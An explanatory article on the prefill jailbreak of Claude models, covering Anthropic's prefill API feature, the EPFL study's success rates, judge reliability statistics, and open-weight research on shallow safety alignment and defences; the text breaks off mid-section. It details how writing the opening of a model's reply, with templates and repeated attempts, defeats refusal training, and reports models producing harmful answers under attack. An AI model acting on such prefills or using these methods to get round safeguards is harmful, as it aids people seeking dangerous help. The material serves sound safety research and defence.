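# The prefill jailbreak of Claude 2 and Claude 3

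## What prefilling is and why it was available

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, an April 2024 paper by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion of EPFL in Lausanne, Switzerland, reported a simple way to get past the refusals of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. The researchers wrote the first words of Claude's reply themselves, as if it had already agreed to a harmful request, and Claude went on to answer. Combined with a long prompt and repeated tries, this scored 100% on their 50 test requests.

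The method needed no special access. Anthropic's API, which outside programs use to send requests to Claude, let any caller write the start of Claude's reply. Anthropic called this prefilling and recommended it to developers.

### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes in all the text so far, gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and picks one. That token joins the text, and the model repeats the step on the slightly longer text. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, write the probability of the next token as

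$$P_M(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where M is the model, x is the request, and y<sub>&lt;t</sub> stands for the tokens of the reply that come before position t. In ordinary use the model has picked all of those earlier tokens itself. With a prefill, the caller fixes the first k of them, and the first token the model gets to choose is

$$y_{k+1} \sim P_M(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$$

where the hat marks the caller's words. This is the same function with different contents. Nothing in it records who wrote the earlier tokens, so words that the caller typed enter the calculation just as the model's own words would.

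The model also receives a chat as one long run of text. It usually opens with a system prompt, which holds standing instructions from whoever built the application. The user's messages and the assistant turns, which the model is supposed to write, come next, and special markers show where each begins. *J-Anchor* (2026), a paper on defending against prefill attacks, numbers the positions in this text continuously. The request starts at 0, the marker that opens the assistant turn is at a later position a, and the reply starts at p. If the caller prefills k tokens, the model writes freely only from p + k.

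Anthropic's first API format made this layout visible. The caller sent a single string, with labels for the human and assistant turns and any system prompt placed before the first label. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Legacy API*, the last turn had to be the assistant's. The string normally ended right after the assistant label, so a caller could prefill the reply by adding a few words there, without any extra feature.

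The later format replaced the string with a list of messages, each labeled with a role. Anthropic could have dropped prefilling at that point, but kept it. In a migration guide, under the heading "Putting words in Claude's mouth", Anthropic told developers to make the last message in the list an assistant message. In the guide's example, that message is a greeting that stops just before the speaker's name, and Claude fills in "Claude". So prefilling probably began as a by-product of the old format, and Anthropic kept it because it thought the ability was worth having.

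The attack has to get past refusal training, which Andriushchenko and colleagues describe as a fine-tuning phase (a further round of training) that steers the model towards replies people judge safe and teaches it to decline harmful requests. This training shifts the probabilities in the formula above. A prefill occupies the first positions of the reply, where, according to Struppek and colleagues, refusal training often makes the words of a refusal very likely after a harmful prompt.

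### What Anthropic offered it for

The standard example in Anthropic's documentation is a routine data-extraction task. In *Prefill Claude's response*, a page from about the time of Claude 2.1, a caller asks Claude to extract the name, size, price and colour of a smart-home device from a product description and return them as JSON, a text format for data. The caller then adds an assistant message containing only `{`, the opening brace of the JSON. Claude's reply begins with `"name": "SmartHome Mini"` and ends at the closing brace.

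In a later edition of the page, Anthropic printed the same request without the brace for comparison. Claude introduced the data with a sentence, put the JSON in a code block, repeated the facts as a list and offered further help. A person would hardly mind, but a program that expects JSON and nothing else would fail at the first word. (The brace does not come back with the reply, so the program has to put it back on the front.)

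By 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* listed four uses for prefilling: directing Claude's actions, skipping preambles, enforcing formats such as JSON or XML, and keeping Claude in character during role-play. Its role-play example was a conversation fifty turns long in which Claude plays Sherlock Holmes. When the user shows it a muddy shoe, Claude breaks character and answers as an AI assistant. If the caller starts the reply with Holmes's name in square brackets, Claude stays in character.

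Some of these uses resemble the attack more closely than prefilling a brace does. In one code sample on the 2025 page, the user asks Claude for its favourite colour. The prefill has Claude say that it doesn't have one but would pick green if it had to, and stops at the word "because", leaving Claude to give reasons for a concession it didn't write. Another use involved Claude 2.1, which often failed to answer questions that depended on a single sentence deep inside a very long document. The developer and blogger Simon Willison (2023) reported that prefilling one sentence, which announced the most relevant passage, had raised the model's score on Anthropic's own test from 27% to 98%. The technology site The Decoder described the effect as overcoming the model's reluctance to answer from a sentence that looked out of place.

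Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* explains how developers can work without prefills, which models from Claude 4.6 onward reject. It lists helping to "steer around unnecessary refusals" among their former uses, so honest callers were also using prefills to get answers from a model that would otherwise have refused. The API applied the prefill whether or not the refusal was unnecessary, which left that judgment to the caller.

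Anthropic advertised prefilling as a "unique ability" of Claude. Andriushchenko and colleagues noted that other providers, including OpenAI, did not commonly offer it.

### Writing the words and asking for them

Prefilling is easy to confuse with asking for a reply that begins in a certain way, which anyone can do in an ordinary chat window. That instruction is part of the request, the x in the formula, and the model still chooses every word of the reply, so it can decline at the first token. With a prefill, the opening words of the reply are already in place before the model starts writing. Anthropic's *Formatting Output and Speaking for Claude*, a chapter of its prompting tutorial, explains that the caller is "basically telling Claude that Claude has already said something". In one of the chapter's exercises, Claude names Michael Jordan as the best basketball player of all time, and the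 student has to get a detailed case for Stephen Curry by changing only the prefill.

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) studied the hostile version of the instruction, which they call prefix injection. Their attacker has only a chat interface, with no access to the system prompt or message history, and asks the model to begin with an innocuous-looking opening that would seldom come before a refusal in ordinary text. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model writes the opening because training penalises it for refusing harmless instructions, and that it then goes on to answer because a refusal is unlikely to follow that opening.

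As a control, they also changed the requested opening to a bare greeting, and GPT-4 no longer gave the harmful answers. This suggests that the content of the opening caused those answers, not the mere presence of an instruction. If their account is right, prefilling skips the first step, where the model could still have refused, and leaves the second unchanged.

The EPFL researchers combined prefilling with a prompt template, a fixed set of instructions wrapped around every harmful request. The template told Claude how to begin its response, and the prefill began the response that way, so the 100% success rate cannot be credited to prefilling alone.

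### How researchers count a jailbreak

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. When researchers have hundreds of replies to grade, they usually use a judge, which is either another model or a simple rule, to decide whether the jailbreak worked in each case. Andriushchenko and colleagues used GPT-4 to score each reply from 1 to 10 and counted only a 10 as success.

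The attack success rate is then the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, object to the name, since it suggests the share of attacks that work when the figure really gives the share of goals that an attacker reaches. The two come apart once the attacker may try again. A language model normally samples its tokens with some randomness, so the same prompt can draw a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. Each such try is a restart, and "10 restarts" means up to ten attempts at a request. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

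$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 98% chance of at least one success over 392 attempts. Even with only ten attempts, a prompt that works one time in five will succeed at least once about 89% of the time. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

The EPFL group turned to prefilling because Anthropic did not reveal Claude's log-probabilities, the scores a model assigns to possible next tokens. Where an API did reveal these scores, the researchers ran a random search. They added a string of tokens to the prompt, altered a few at a time, and kept each change that made an agreeable first word more likely. After up to 10,000 rounds, the model would often start its reply with that word. The search could not run directly on Claude, but Anthropic's API let the caller write the agreeable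 opening that the search was meant to produce. The group calls both methods adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular model or defence under test.

### What was known before April 2024

In a July 2023 paper, Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first, competing objectives, explains prefix injection. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. The second, mismatched generalization, arises because pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training does. A large model can read a request in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits, but its training probably never included a refusal of such a request.

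Attacks built on the two ideas succeeded on all 32 requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's adversarial testing. The targets included GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. Both companies received and acknowledged preliminary results, so by mid-2023 Anthropic had reason to know that a well-chosen opening could get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

In December 2023, researchers moved from asking a model for the opening of its answer to writing it themselves, using open-weight models. Anyone can download the parameters of these models, so the user controls all the text the model continues, including the assistant turn. In *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*, Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023) tested this approach on two sizes each of Meta's Llama-2 and of Vicuna. For each of 485 harmful requests, a helper model without safety training wrote a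 short opening that agreed to help and then broke off in the middle of the first real sentence. Vega and colleagues suspected that a model has trouble refusing partway through a sentence that begins a compliant answer.

Without an attack, the smaller Llama-2 produced almost nothing harmful. A bare phrase of agreement drew harmful replies to 35% of the requests, and the longer opening to 91%, according to the one author who read all the replies. The second figure was 66% with an automated judge, which tended to rate a reply as safe if it contained an apology, even alongside harmful content. With the same judge, the figure for the larger Llama-2 was 51%. Vicuna's safeguards were so weak that the bare phrase worked nearly as well as the longer opening, at about 85% for each.

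Some successful attacks produced only vague or incorrect information, and the authors did not try to measure its quality. But the helper took only about a second per opening when it worked in batches, while search-based attacks could take an hour or two per request.

Vega and colleagues presented the attack as a problem for open models. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker could add nothing after the marker that opens the assistant turn, which they considered reasonable for closed models. In an appendix, they wrote more precisely that an application or API is safe from the attack if it stops users from supplying the start of the reply, whether its model is open or closed. They said OpenAI's services probably met this condition. Anthropic's API let users supply the start of the reply, and that same month the company was showing developers how much one prefilled sentence could do.

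## The EPFL experiment on Claude

Andriushchenko and colleagues reported results for six Claude models: Claude 2.0, Claude 2.1, the three sizes of Claude 3 (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from smallest to largest) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They added Claude 3.5 Sonnet after the first version of the paper because Anthropic didn't release it until June 2024. They presented the work as a poster at a 2024 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, and the final version appeared at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

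### Fifty requests and a strict judge

The requests came from AdvBench, a public collection that researchers use to compare jailbreaks. AdvBench contains many near-duplicates, so Chao, Robey and colleagues selected a subset of 50 requests for *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023). The EPFL group used the same subset, so each request is worth two percentage points, and a score of 98% means that the attack failed on one request.

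The group settled on one prompt template per model and changed only the request inside it. The template told the model how to begin its reply and gave rules for the layout. The group allowed up to 100 restarts per request.

The instructions for the GPT-4 judge also came from Chao and colleagues. The judge should score a refusal or an irrelevant answer as 1 on a ten-point scale. Only a 10 counted as a success, and that score is for a reply that directly and fully violates ethical, legal or safety guidelines and answers the whole request.

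To test GPT-4 as a judge, Chao and colleagues had three experts label 100 pairs of requests and replies, about half of them real jailbreaks. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the experts on 88% of the pairs. It wrongly counted 16% of the harmless replies as jailbreaks and missed 7% of the real ones. Later checks gave somewhat better results. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a standard jailbreak test co-authored by all three EPFL researchers, reported 90% agreement and 10% false positives. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), which used replies to the same 50 AdvBench requests, reported 92% agreement and 4.8% false positives.

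The EPFL group also ran a rule-based judge, which searches each reply for stock refusal phrases and counts the reply as a jailbreak if it finds none. This method takes little compute, but on the *JailbreakBench* examples it agreed with the experts only 56% of the time and counted 64% of the harmless replies as jailbreaks.

### Why Claude needed its own attack

The random search that the group used on other models depends on detecting very small improvements. For example, a change to the added string might raise the chance of an agreeable first word from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand. The model would almost certainly refuse either way, and only the log-probabilities would show that the second string is better. Anthropic's API returned only Claude's text, so the search could not have detected such improvements.

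One way around this is a transfer attack, in which the researcher finds a prompt that works on another model and tries it on the target. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried this on Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus, and the success rate was 0% on both.

Those results alone might have suggested that these two models were hard to jailbreak, as earlier results had. Chao and colleagues tested two older Claude models with prompts that had worked on Vicuna or GPT-4, and at most 2% succeeded. They also attacked Claude directly with PAIR, a method in which a second language model rewrites the prompt after each failure. PAIR succeeded on 6% of the 50 AdvBench requests against each of the two models.

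The researchers were already using prefilling, though not on Claude. They needed the rewriting model to produce JSON, so when it was an open model, they started its output with a brace. They wrote that they could not do this with closed models because they had no control over how the reply began, but Anthropic's API would have given them that control with Claude.

A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of safety, because it shows only that certain prompts developed for other models failed. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao and colleagues write that transfer attacks on defences give a lower bound on worst-case attack success, and they recommend adaptive attacks instead. Prefilling succeeded 100% of the time on the two Claude models where transfer attacks had a 0% success rate.

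Andriushchenko and colleagues treat this as the common theme of their paper. They also attacked R2D2, a model trained by its developers to resist an earlier attack that adds a string to the prompt, and found it very sensitive to prompts containing worked examples. By their account, each model had its own weak point, and an attacker who looked for it would find it.

### With the prefill and without it

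Separating the effect of the prefill from those of the template and the repeated attempts requires looking at a single attempt with the template held fixed. The table gives the success rates, as judged by GPT-4, for every model except Claude 2.1.

| Model | Template alone | Template and prefill | Requests gained, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 92% | 92% | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 96% | 48 |
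| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 98% | 48 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 76% | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 100% | 26 |

(The paper also gives 100% for Haiku with the prefill in what appears to be the same setting. The difference is two requests.)

Across the three Claude 3 models, the template alone got one answer in 150 attempts. Adding the prefill raised that to 135.

On Claude 2.0, by contrast, the template alone worked on 92% of the requests, and adding the prefill did not change that figure. Claude 2.0's high score is therefore not evidence that prefilling works. Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls in between, with about half the requests succeeding without a prefill. It is a little surprising that the template worked so much more often on this newer model than on Opus, but a different template might have reversed the order.

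The jump from 0% to 76% on Opus took one attempt per request, so repetition cannot explain it. Chouldechova and colleagues object that in many jailbreak studies, success credited to a clever attack may come from repeated attempts. They took 160 plain requests from another group's test and put each to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, using very random sampling and no jailbreak. At least one reply passed the judge for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the other group's comparison, which was the EPFL attack, had scored 88% on the same model. The two groups used different judges, and many of the 160 requests were not really harmful, so the 83% is probably too high as a measure of danger. Even so, an attack that gets 50 or 100 attempts should be compared with repeating the plain request the same number of times.

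The group also tested the prefill on Opus without the template. It succeeded on 64% of the 50 requests in one attempt and on 96% within ten. Adding the template raised the one-attempt figure to 76%, a difference of six requests that could be due to chance in a sample this small. The judge detected no successes with the template alone, so most of the attack's success on Opus came from the prefill, a few words at the start of the reply.

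The 96% is also informative about the two requests that failed. If every request had a 64% chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance that a given request would fail ten times in a row would be

$$(1 - 0.64)^{10} \approx 0.00004$$

or about one in 27,000. Two such failures among 50 requests are very hard to put down to bad luck. Some requests must have been much harder than others, even with the same prefill method and the same model.

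### Claude 2.1, the stubborn one

Claude 2.1 took far more attempts to jailbreak than the other models. The template and prefill together worked on only seven of the 50 requests at the first attempt. The table compares the results with those expected if every request had the same independent 14% chance of success on each attempt.

| Attempts allowed | Observed success | Expected with equal 14% chances |
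|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 10 | 64% | 78% |
| 100 | 100% | almost exactly 100% |

The middle figure in the last column comes from

$$1 - (1 - 0.14)^{10} \approx 0.78$$

The observed 64% is lower, as would be expected if the requests differed in difficulty. Easy requests would succeed early, so further attempts at them would add nothing, while hard ones would keep failing. Chouldechova and colleagues found such differences on Llama 2 when they estimated the chance of success for each request separately.

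This gap is not enough on its own to show that difficulty varied. The 14% comes from only seven successes, and an equal 10% chance on every attempt would give 65% after ten attempts, almost exactly what the group observed. The failures on Opus are much better evidence.

The Claude 2.1 figures have a more serious problem. Andriushchenko and colleagues report in an appendix that this model had an unusual way of not answering. It would repeat an outline without filling in any of the harmful content. Both judges often counted this as a jailbreak, a kind of false positive that the researchers say was rare on other models.

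With 100 attempts per request, even a rare mistake by the judge matters. Suppose that Claude 2.1 never gave a harmful answer to some request, but that 3% of its replies were outlines that the judge wrongly scored as 10. The chance of at least one false success would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.03)^{100} \approx 0.95$$

The 3% is only an illustration, since finding the true rate would require checking all the replies. But it shows why the last step, from 64% to 100%, is the least trustworthy part of the Claude results. If the judges were more lenient towards Claude 2.1 than towards the other models, Claude 2.1 was even more resistant than its scores suggest. Chouldechova and colleagues use this case to argue that researchers should report a judge's errors separately for each model.

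*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) later found the same problem on a larger scale. For the study, people labeled 6,642 replies that an automated judge had marked as harmful, drawn from four open-weight models. The judge's mistakes especially benefited attacks that sample many replies, because each new reply was another chance for an error. The paper recommends collecting several replies that the judge marks as harmful for each request, not just one. It didn't test GPT-4 with the ten-point scale, so its results can't be used to correct the figure for Claude 2.1.

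### How much weight 100% can bear

Suppose, for the moment, that the judge made no mistakes. Success on 50 out of 50 requests would still not mean that the attack always works. If the true success rate on similar requests were p, the chance of 50 successes in a row would be p<sup>50</sup>. Setting this equal to 2.5%, the usual cut-off at the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, gives

$$p = 0.025^{1/50} \approx 0.93$$

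So the result is compatible with a true rate as low as about 93%, though for someone defending a model, the difference between 93% and 100% hardly matters.

The words "similar requests" matter more, because the calculation treats the 50 requests as a random draw from a larger pool, when Chao and colleagues selected them from a single collection. *JailbreakBench* gives some idea of the results on other requests. Chao and colleagues put together 100, of which 55 were new and only 18 came from AdvBench, and used Llama-3-70B as the judge. The EPFL group's random search scored 89% on Vicuna, 90% on the smallest Llama-2 and 93% on GPT-3.5, while the group's own paper reports 100% for all three. The requests, the judge and the number of attempts may each have contributed to the drop. *JailbreakBench* has no matching figure for prefilling on Claude, because its rules forbid attackers to prefill the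 reply.

The two judges in the EPFL experiment gave different success rates. Where GPT-4 gave the attack 100%, the rule-based judge gave between 86% and 98%. (The lowest figure is for Claude 2.1, which the paper lists elsewhere as 80%.) The lower figures aren't necessarily more cautious, because the list of phrases that Chao and colleagues print for a judge of this kind includes words such as "illegal" and "unethical". With that list, a full answer to a harmful request would count as a refusal if it ended with a warning that the act is illegal, while an empty outline would count as a jailbreak because it contains none of the listed words.

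One can at least ask whether ordinary errors by GPT-4 could have produced the effect of prefilling. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation between the true success rate α and the rate that a judge reports, for one attempt per request:

$$E[\text{reported rate}] = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

TPR is the share of real jailbreaks that the judge labels as jailbreaks, and FPR is the share of harmless replies that it labels as jailbreaks. With the error rates from *JailbreakBench* (a TPR of about 91% and an FPR of 10%), the 76% reported for Claude 3 Opus corresponds to a true rate of about 82%. With the worse error rates from the 2023 paper, the true rate is about 78%. Both corrected figures are slightly higher than the reported one because the judge misses more jailbreaks than it counts by mistake.

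This correction assumes that GPT-4 makes the same mistakes on prefilled replies as on others, which may be wrong. Every prefilled reply starts with words of agreement, so a judge that gives too much weight to the opening would count too many of them as successful jailbreaks. People who label replies by hand can guard against this, as *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) did when it labelled 600 jailbreak attempts by the substance of the whole reply and disregarded "compliant-sounding openings". The EPFL scale also offers some protection, since a reply that agrees and then gives nothing should not get a 10, although some of Claude 2.1's empty outlines did.

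Finally, an answer from Claude could score 10 and still be useless to someone trying to do harm. GPT-4, the judge, was instructed to consider accuracy, but it could only read the reply, not run the code or try out the instructions. Human labels often have the same limitation. The people who labelled replies for *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated whether the model was willing to comply, and could mark a reply as harmful even if its code wouldn't run or its instructions would fail.

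## Why an opening phrase can undo a refusal: tests on open-weight models

The EPFL researchers showed that prefilling worked on Claude but could not show why. Anthropic keeps Claude's parameters private, so other researchers have looked for the cause in open-weight models, where they can read the probability of each token, record the model's intermediate computations, and retrain the model.

Their findings apply to Claude only by analogy. Claude also writes one token at a time and went through refusal training, so an explanation that needs only those facts probably holds for it. An explanation that depends on the details of the training may not, and outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's training to check. Size also limits the comparison, since most of the detailed measurements come from models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which is small for a commercial system.

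### Two probabilities multiplied together

A prefill of k tokens changes the distribution from which the model draws the first token it chooses:

$$P_M(\cdot \mid x) \;\longrightarrow\; P_M(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$$

Refusal training could make agreement very unlikely without the prefill and hardly affect what the model writes after it. To see what would follow, split a harmful reply h into its first k tokens and the rest. The probability that the model writes all of it is

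$$P_M(h \mid x) = P_M(h_{\le k} \mid x) \cdot P_M(h_{>k} \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

A caller who supplies the opening removes the first factor, and only the second is left.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model begins its reply by agreeing in 1% of attempts at some harmful request, goes on to help in 90% of those replies, and never helps after any other opening. It complies in 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9% of attempts. If the caller supplies the agreeing opening, the same model complies in 90%.

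The same arithmetic fits the two extremes of the EPFL results. Claude 2.0 answered most requests with the template alone, so the first factor was close to 1 and a prefill could raise the success rate only slightly. Claude 3 Opus answered no requests with the template alone but most with a prefill, which is consistent with a tiny first factor and a large second one.

The example assumes that a supplied opening works as well as one the model generated itself, which may be too generous. A model that starts to help without a supplied opening may do so because it treated the request as harmless. Forcing the same words onto a plainly dangerous request might not make it comply, so the second factor has to be measured.

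### Safety a few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that refusal training mostly changes a model's probabilities for the first few tokens of a reply. They call this shallow safety alignment. In the extreme case, training would push the probability of the first harmful token to 0 but leave the probability of the rest of the harmful reply, given that token, at 1. The full reply would then have probability 0, and the model would look perfectly safe in a test without prefills.

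Part of their evidence comes from models that never had refusal training. They gave 330 harmful instructions to the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which had only learned to continue text, and prefilled the replies with the first words of a refusal. Depending on the wording, the rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. A few words were enough to make a model without refusal training look fairly safe, so refusal training could achieve the same effect just by making those words likely. The refusal-trained versions did open with a stock refusal phrase on more than 96% of the instructions.

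To see whether training had taken the shortcut, Qi and colleagues fed harmful answers to the trained and base versions and compared their predictions at each position t:

$$D_{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

This quantity, the KL divergence, is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. For both Llama and Gemma, it was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Late in a harmful answer, the trained model predicted nearly the same words as the untrained one.

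Qi and colleagues blame the training data. People who write sample refusals don't begin with half a harmful answer and then change course. In reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own replies, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful opening that would lower its score. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that the later words of a refusal carry little information for training, so training mainly changes how replies begin. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) likewise reports that the training signal is strong at early positions and weak at later ones. If these explanations are right, training on more refusals of the usual kind wouldn't help much.

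In the prefill test, Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies began with the first tokens of harmful answers to the same 330 instructions. The right-hand column shows the results after Qi and colleagues retrained the model.

| Tokens prefilled | Attack success, original model | Attack success, retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

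Five tokens did most of the damage to the original model, and another 35 added only 15 percentage points.

The retraining used 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, Qi and colleagues trained the model to refuse immediately. The other half, they gave it the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained it to switch to the refusal, often in mid-sentence. They also mixed in harmless instructions with the model's original answers to keep it useful. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

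This is good evidence for their account, because they changed the depth of the training and the weakness mostly went away. It isn't conclusive, because the test prefills closely resemble the training examples (both are harmful answers cut off within 100 tokens), so some of the gain may come from training on that format. The model was not trained against an attack that searches for a string to add to the prompt, and that attack still succeeded on 19.0% of AdvBench requests, down from 65.6%.

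This kind of retraining may also reduce a model's helpfulness more than AlpacaEval suggests. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tried it on several models and gave them 50 harmless questions that sound dangerous. Llama3-8B answered 98% of them before the retraining and 26% after.

Other training schemes can also suppress unsafe tokens deeper into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages and compared them with models that had standard preference training. Between positions 20 and 100 of the reply, suppression of unsafe tokens averaged 9.0 on the paper's scale for the models trained in stages and 3.3 for the others. The models trained in stages also resisted prefills better.

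### What the model still registers

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (July 2026), Kwon tested this account by studying models' internal workings. The core experiments used four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. On the smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5B, prefilling a few words of agreement cut the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 100% to 3%.

Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity at the last token of the prompt and estimates how harmful the request is. The requests that Qwen answered under attack scored 0.975 on average. The harmful requests scored 0.966 when the model refused them, and harmless requests scored 0.055. The prefill couldn't have lowered these scores, because it comes after the prompt and the model computes each position only from the text up to that point. But the high scores do show that the model represented the requests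 as harmful even though it answered them.

Kwon added the harm signal back at different points in the reply to find where the refusal was lost. The tested window covered the prefill and the next 18 tokens. Adding the signal to the first half of the window brought refusals back to 42%, about the same as adding it throughout (41%). Refusals were at 6% when it was added to the second half, even at double strength, and at 9% when it was added at a single position at the start of the reply. In another test, Kwon copied the internal state of a refusing model into the early part of attacked replies, and refusals rose to 74%. A random change of the same size had no effect.

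The two studies agree that the outcome depends on the early part of the reply. Kwon presents the multi-token window as an advance on Qi and colleagues, but that team had already written about the first few tokens.

The newer part of Kwon's work is about how a prefill takes effect. A model uses earlier tokens through an operation called attention, and Kwon blocked the first generated tokens from attending to the prefill. Harmful content fell from 51% of replies to 18%. As a control, Kwon removed an equal amount of attention to other tokens, and the rate stayed at 50%. Kwon then repeated the experiment on the base version of Qwen, which has no refusal training for a prefill to defeat. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, with no change in the control.

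The prefill therefore seems to work mainly through the model's ordinary tendency to continue a text as it began. This is consistent with the finding that trained and base models make similar predictions once a harmful answer is under way. Refusal training still had some effect, since the trained model shifted about eight times as much of the freed probability to words of refusal as the base model did.

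The accounts differ over what is shallow. Qi and colleagues apply the word to safety alignment in general. On Kwon's evidence, the recognition of harm is solid, and the weak part is the step from recognition to refusal. A defender could therefore use the existing recognition without having to train the model to refuse at every depth.

Two other studies found similar results. *J-Anchor* tracked the refusal and harm signals token by token through the prefill. Both weakened, but by the end the refusal signal had fallen to the level seen for a harmless request, while the harm signal was still detectable. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that reinserting the tokens that mark the start of the assistant turn makes a model's assessment of harm easy to read again, even deep into a reply.

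In Kwon's experiments, blocking attention to the prefill raised refusals only from 3% to 24%, so the prefill must also act in other ways. Kwon ran the full set of experiments on two small models. On a 7-billion-parameter model, blocking attention still reduced harmful content, but the increase in refusals did not clearly replicate. Kwon counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, a crude method, but in a check of 48 replies without those phrases, 45 did contain harmful content.

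### Fifty models, 115 prefills each

In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues tested 50 models from six providers, including models newer than Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, such as Llama 4, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They used 179 requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also used 23 types of prefill with five versions of each, which gave an attacker up to 115 attempts per request.

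The design avoids two problems with the EPFL figures. The two judge models never saw the prefill, so an agreeable opening could not affect their ratings, and an answer counted only if both rated it as strong help. The researchers also sent each request 115 times without a prefill, to separate the effect of prefilling from that of repeated attempts. Repetition alone got harmful answers from DeepSeek-R1 to 83% of the requests. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused far more consistently.

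Prefill attacks succeeded on close to 100% of requests for nearly every model when success with any of the 23 prefill types counted. Qwen3-Next Thinking, the most resistant of the large recent models, complied with 75% of the requests. An attacker using only the most effective type, with five tries, succeeded on 74% of requests to GLM-4.7 and more than 90% for most of the others.

A general phrase of agreement succeeded only 19.6% of the time on average across six recent models, compared with 73.7% for the most successful type of opening phrase. So newer models have become better at resisting the crudest version of the attack, and the near-perfect totals come from attackers who can choose among many other versions.

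Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family. Kwon did find somewhat more resistance in larger models, with 24% of harmful requests still refused at 7 billion parameters and 15% at 14 billion, but used one fixed prefill. That difference could easily disappear if an attacker had 115 prefills to choose from.

Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, gave more mixed results. Struppek and colleagues placed the prefill at the start of the reasoning. Most of these models then wrote the harmful material in their reasoning but often refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successes, which seems right for open-weight models because whoever runs the model can read its reasoning.

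The attack succeeded less often on GPT-OSS 120B, at 25%. But when the researchers left the model's reasoning empty and prefilled its final answer, the success rate rose to at least 99%. This also made the model less capable, lowering its score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 96.2% by 10 to 54 points, depending on the prefill. A prefill tailored to the way GPT-OSS reasons avoided most of that loss and still succeeded on 92.2% of the harmful requests.

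### Repairs to the model

Coalson and Hong designed their fail-closed method to defend against attacks in the prompt. They find a direction in the model's internal activity that controls refusal, remove it, and train the model to refuse without it. Then they find the next direction, remove both, and train the model again, continuing this way for ten rounds. They aim to give the model several independent ways to refuse, so that it can still refuse if an attacker disables one.

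Against prefills of 5 to 25 tokens, the method cut the average attack success rate across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%. That average represents none of the models well, since the rate was at or below 5.5% for two Gemma models and a Qwen model but between 83.5% and 87.5% for Llama3-8B. Yet six kinds of prompt attack succeeded against Llama3-8B only 0.5% of the time on average, the lowest rate of the five models. Evidently a model can learn to resist hostile prompts very well and remain highly vulnerable to a prefill.

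The side effects also varied. Llama3-8B answered 92% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding questions, down from 98%, and Gemma2-9B answered 76%, down from 100%. Accuracy on general knowledge and reasoning tests hardly changed.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, aimed at prefills directly. They took the probabilities the model gives at the very start of its reply, where a refusal is likely, and trained it to give the same probabilities after every token of a prefill. They measured the compliance that a prefill adds:

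$$P(\text{comply} \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k}) - P(\text{comply} \mid x)$$

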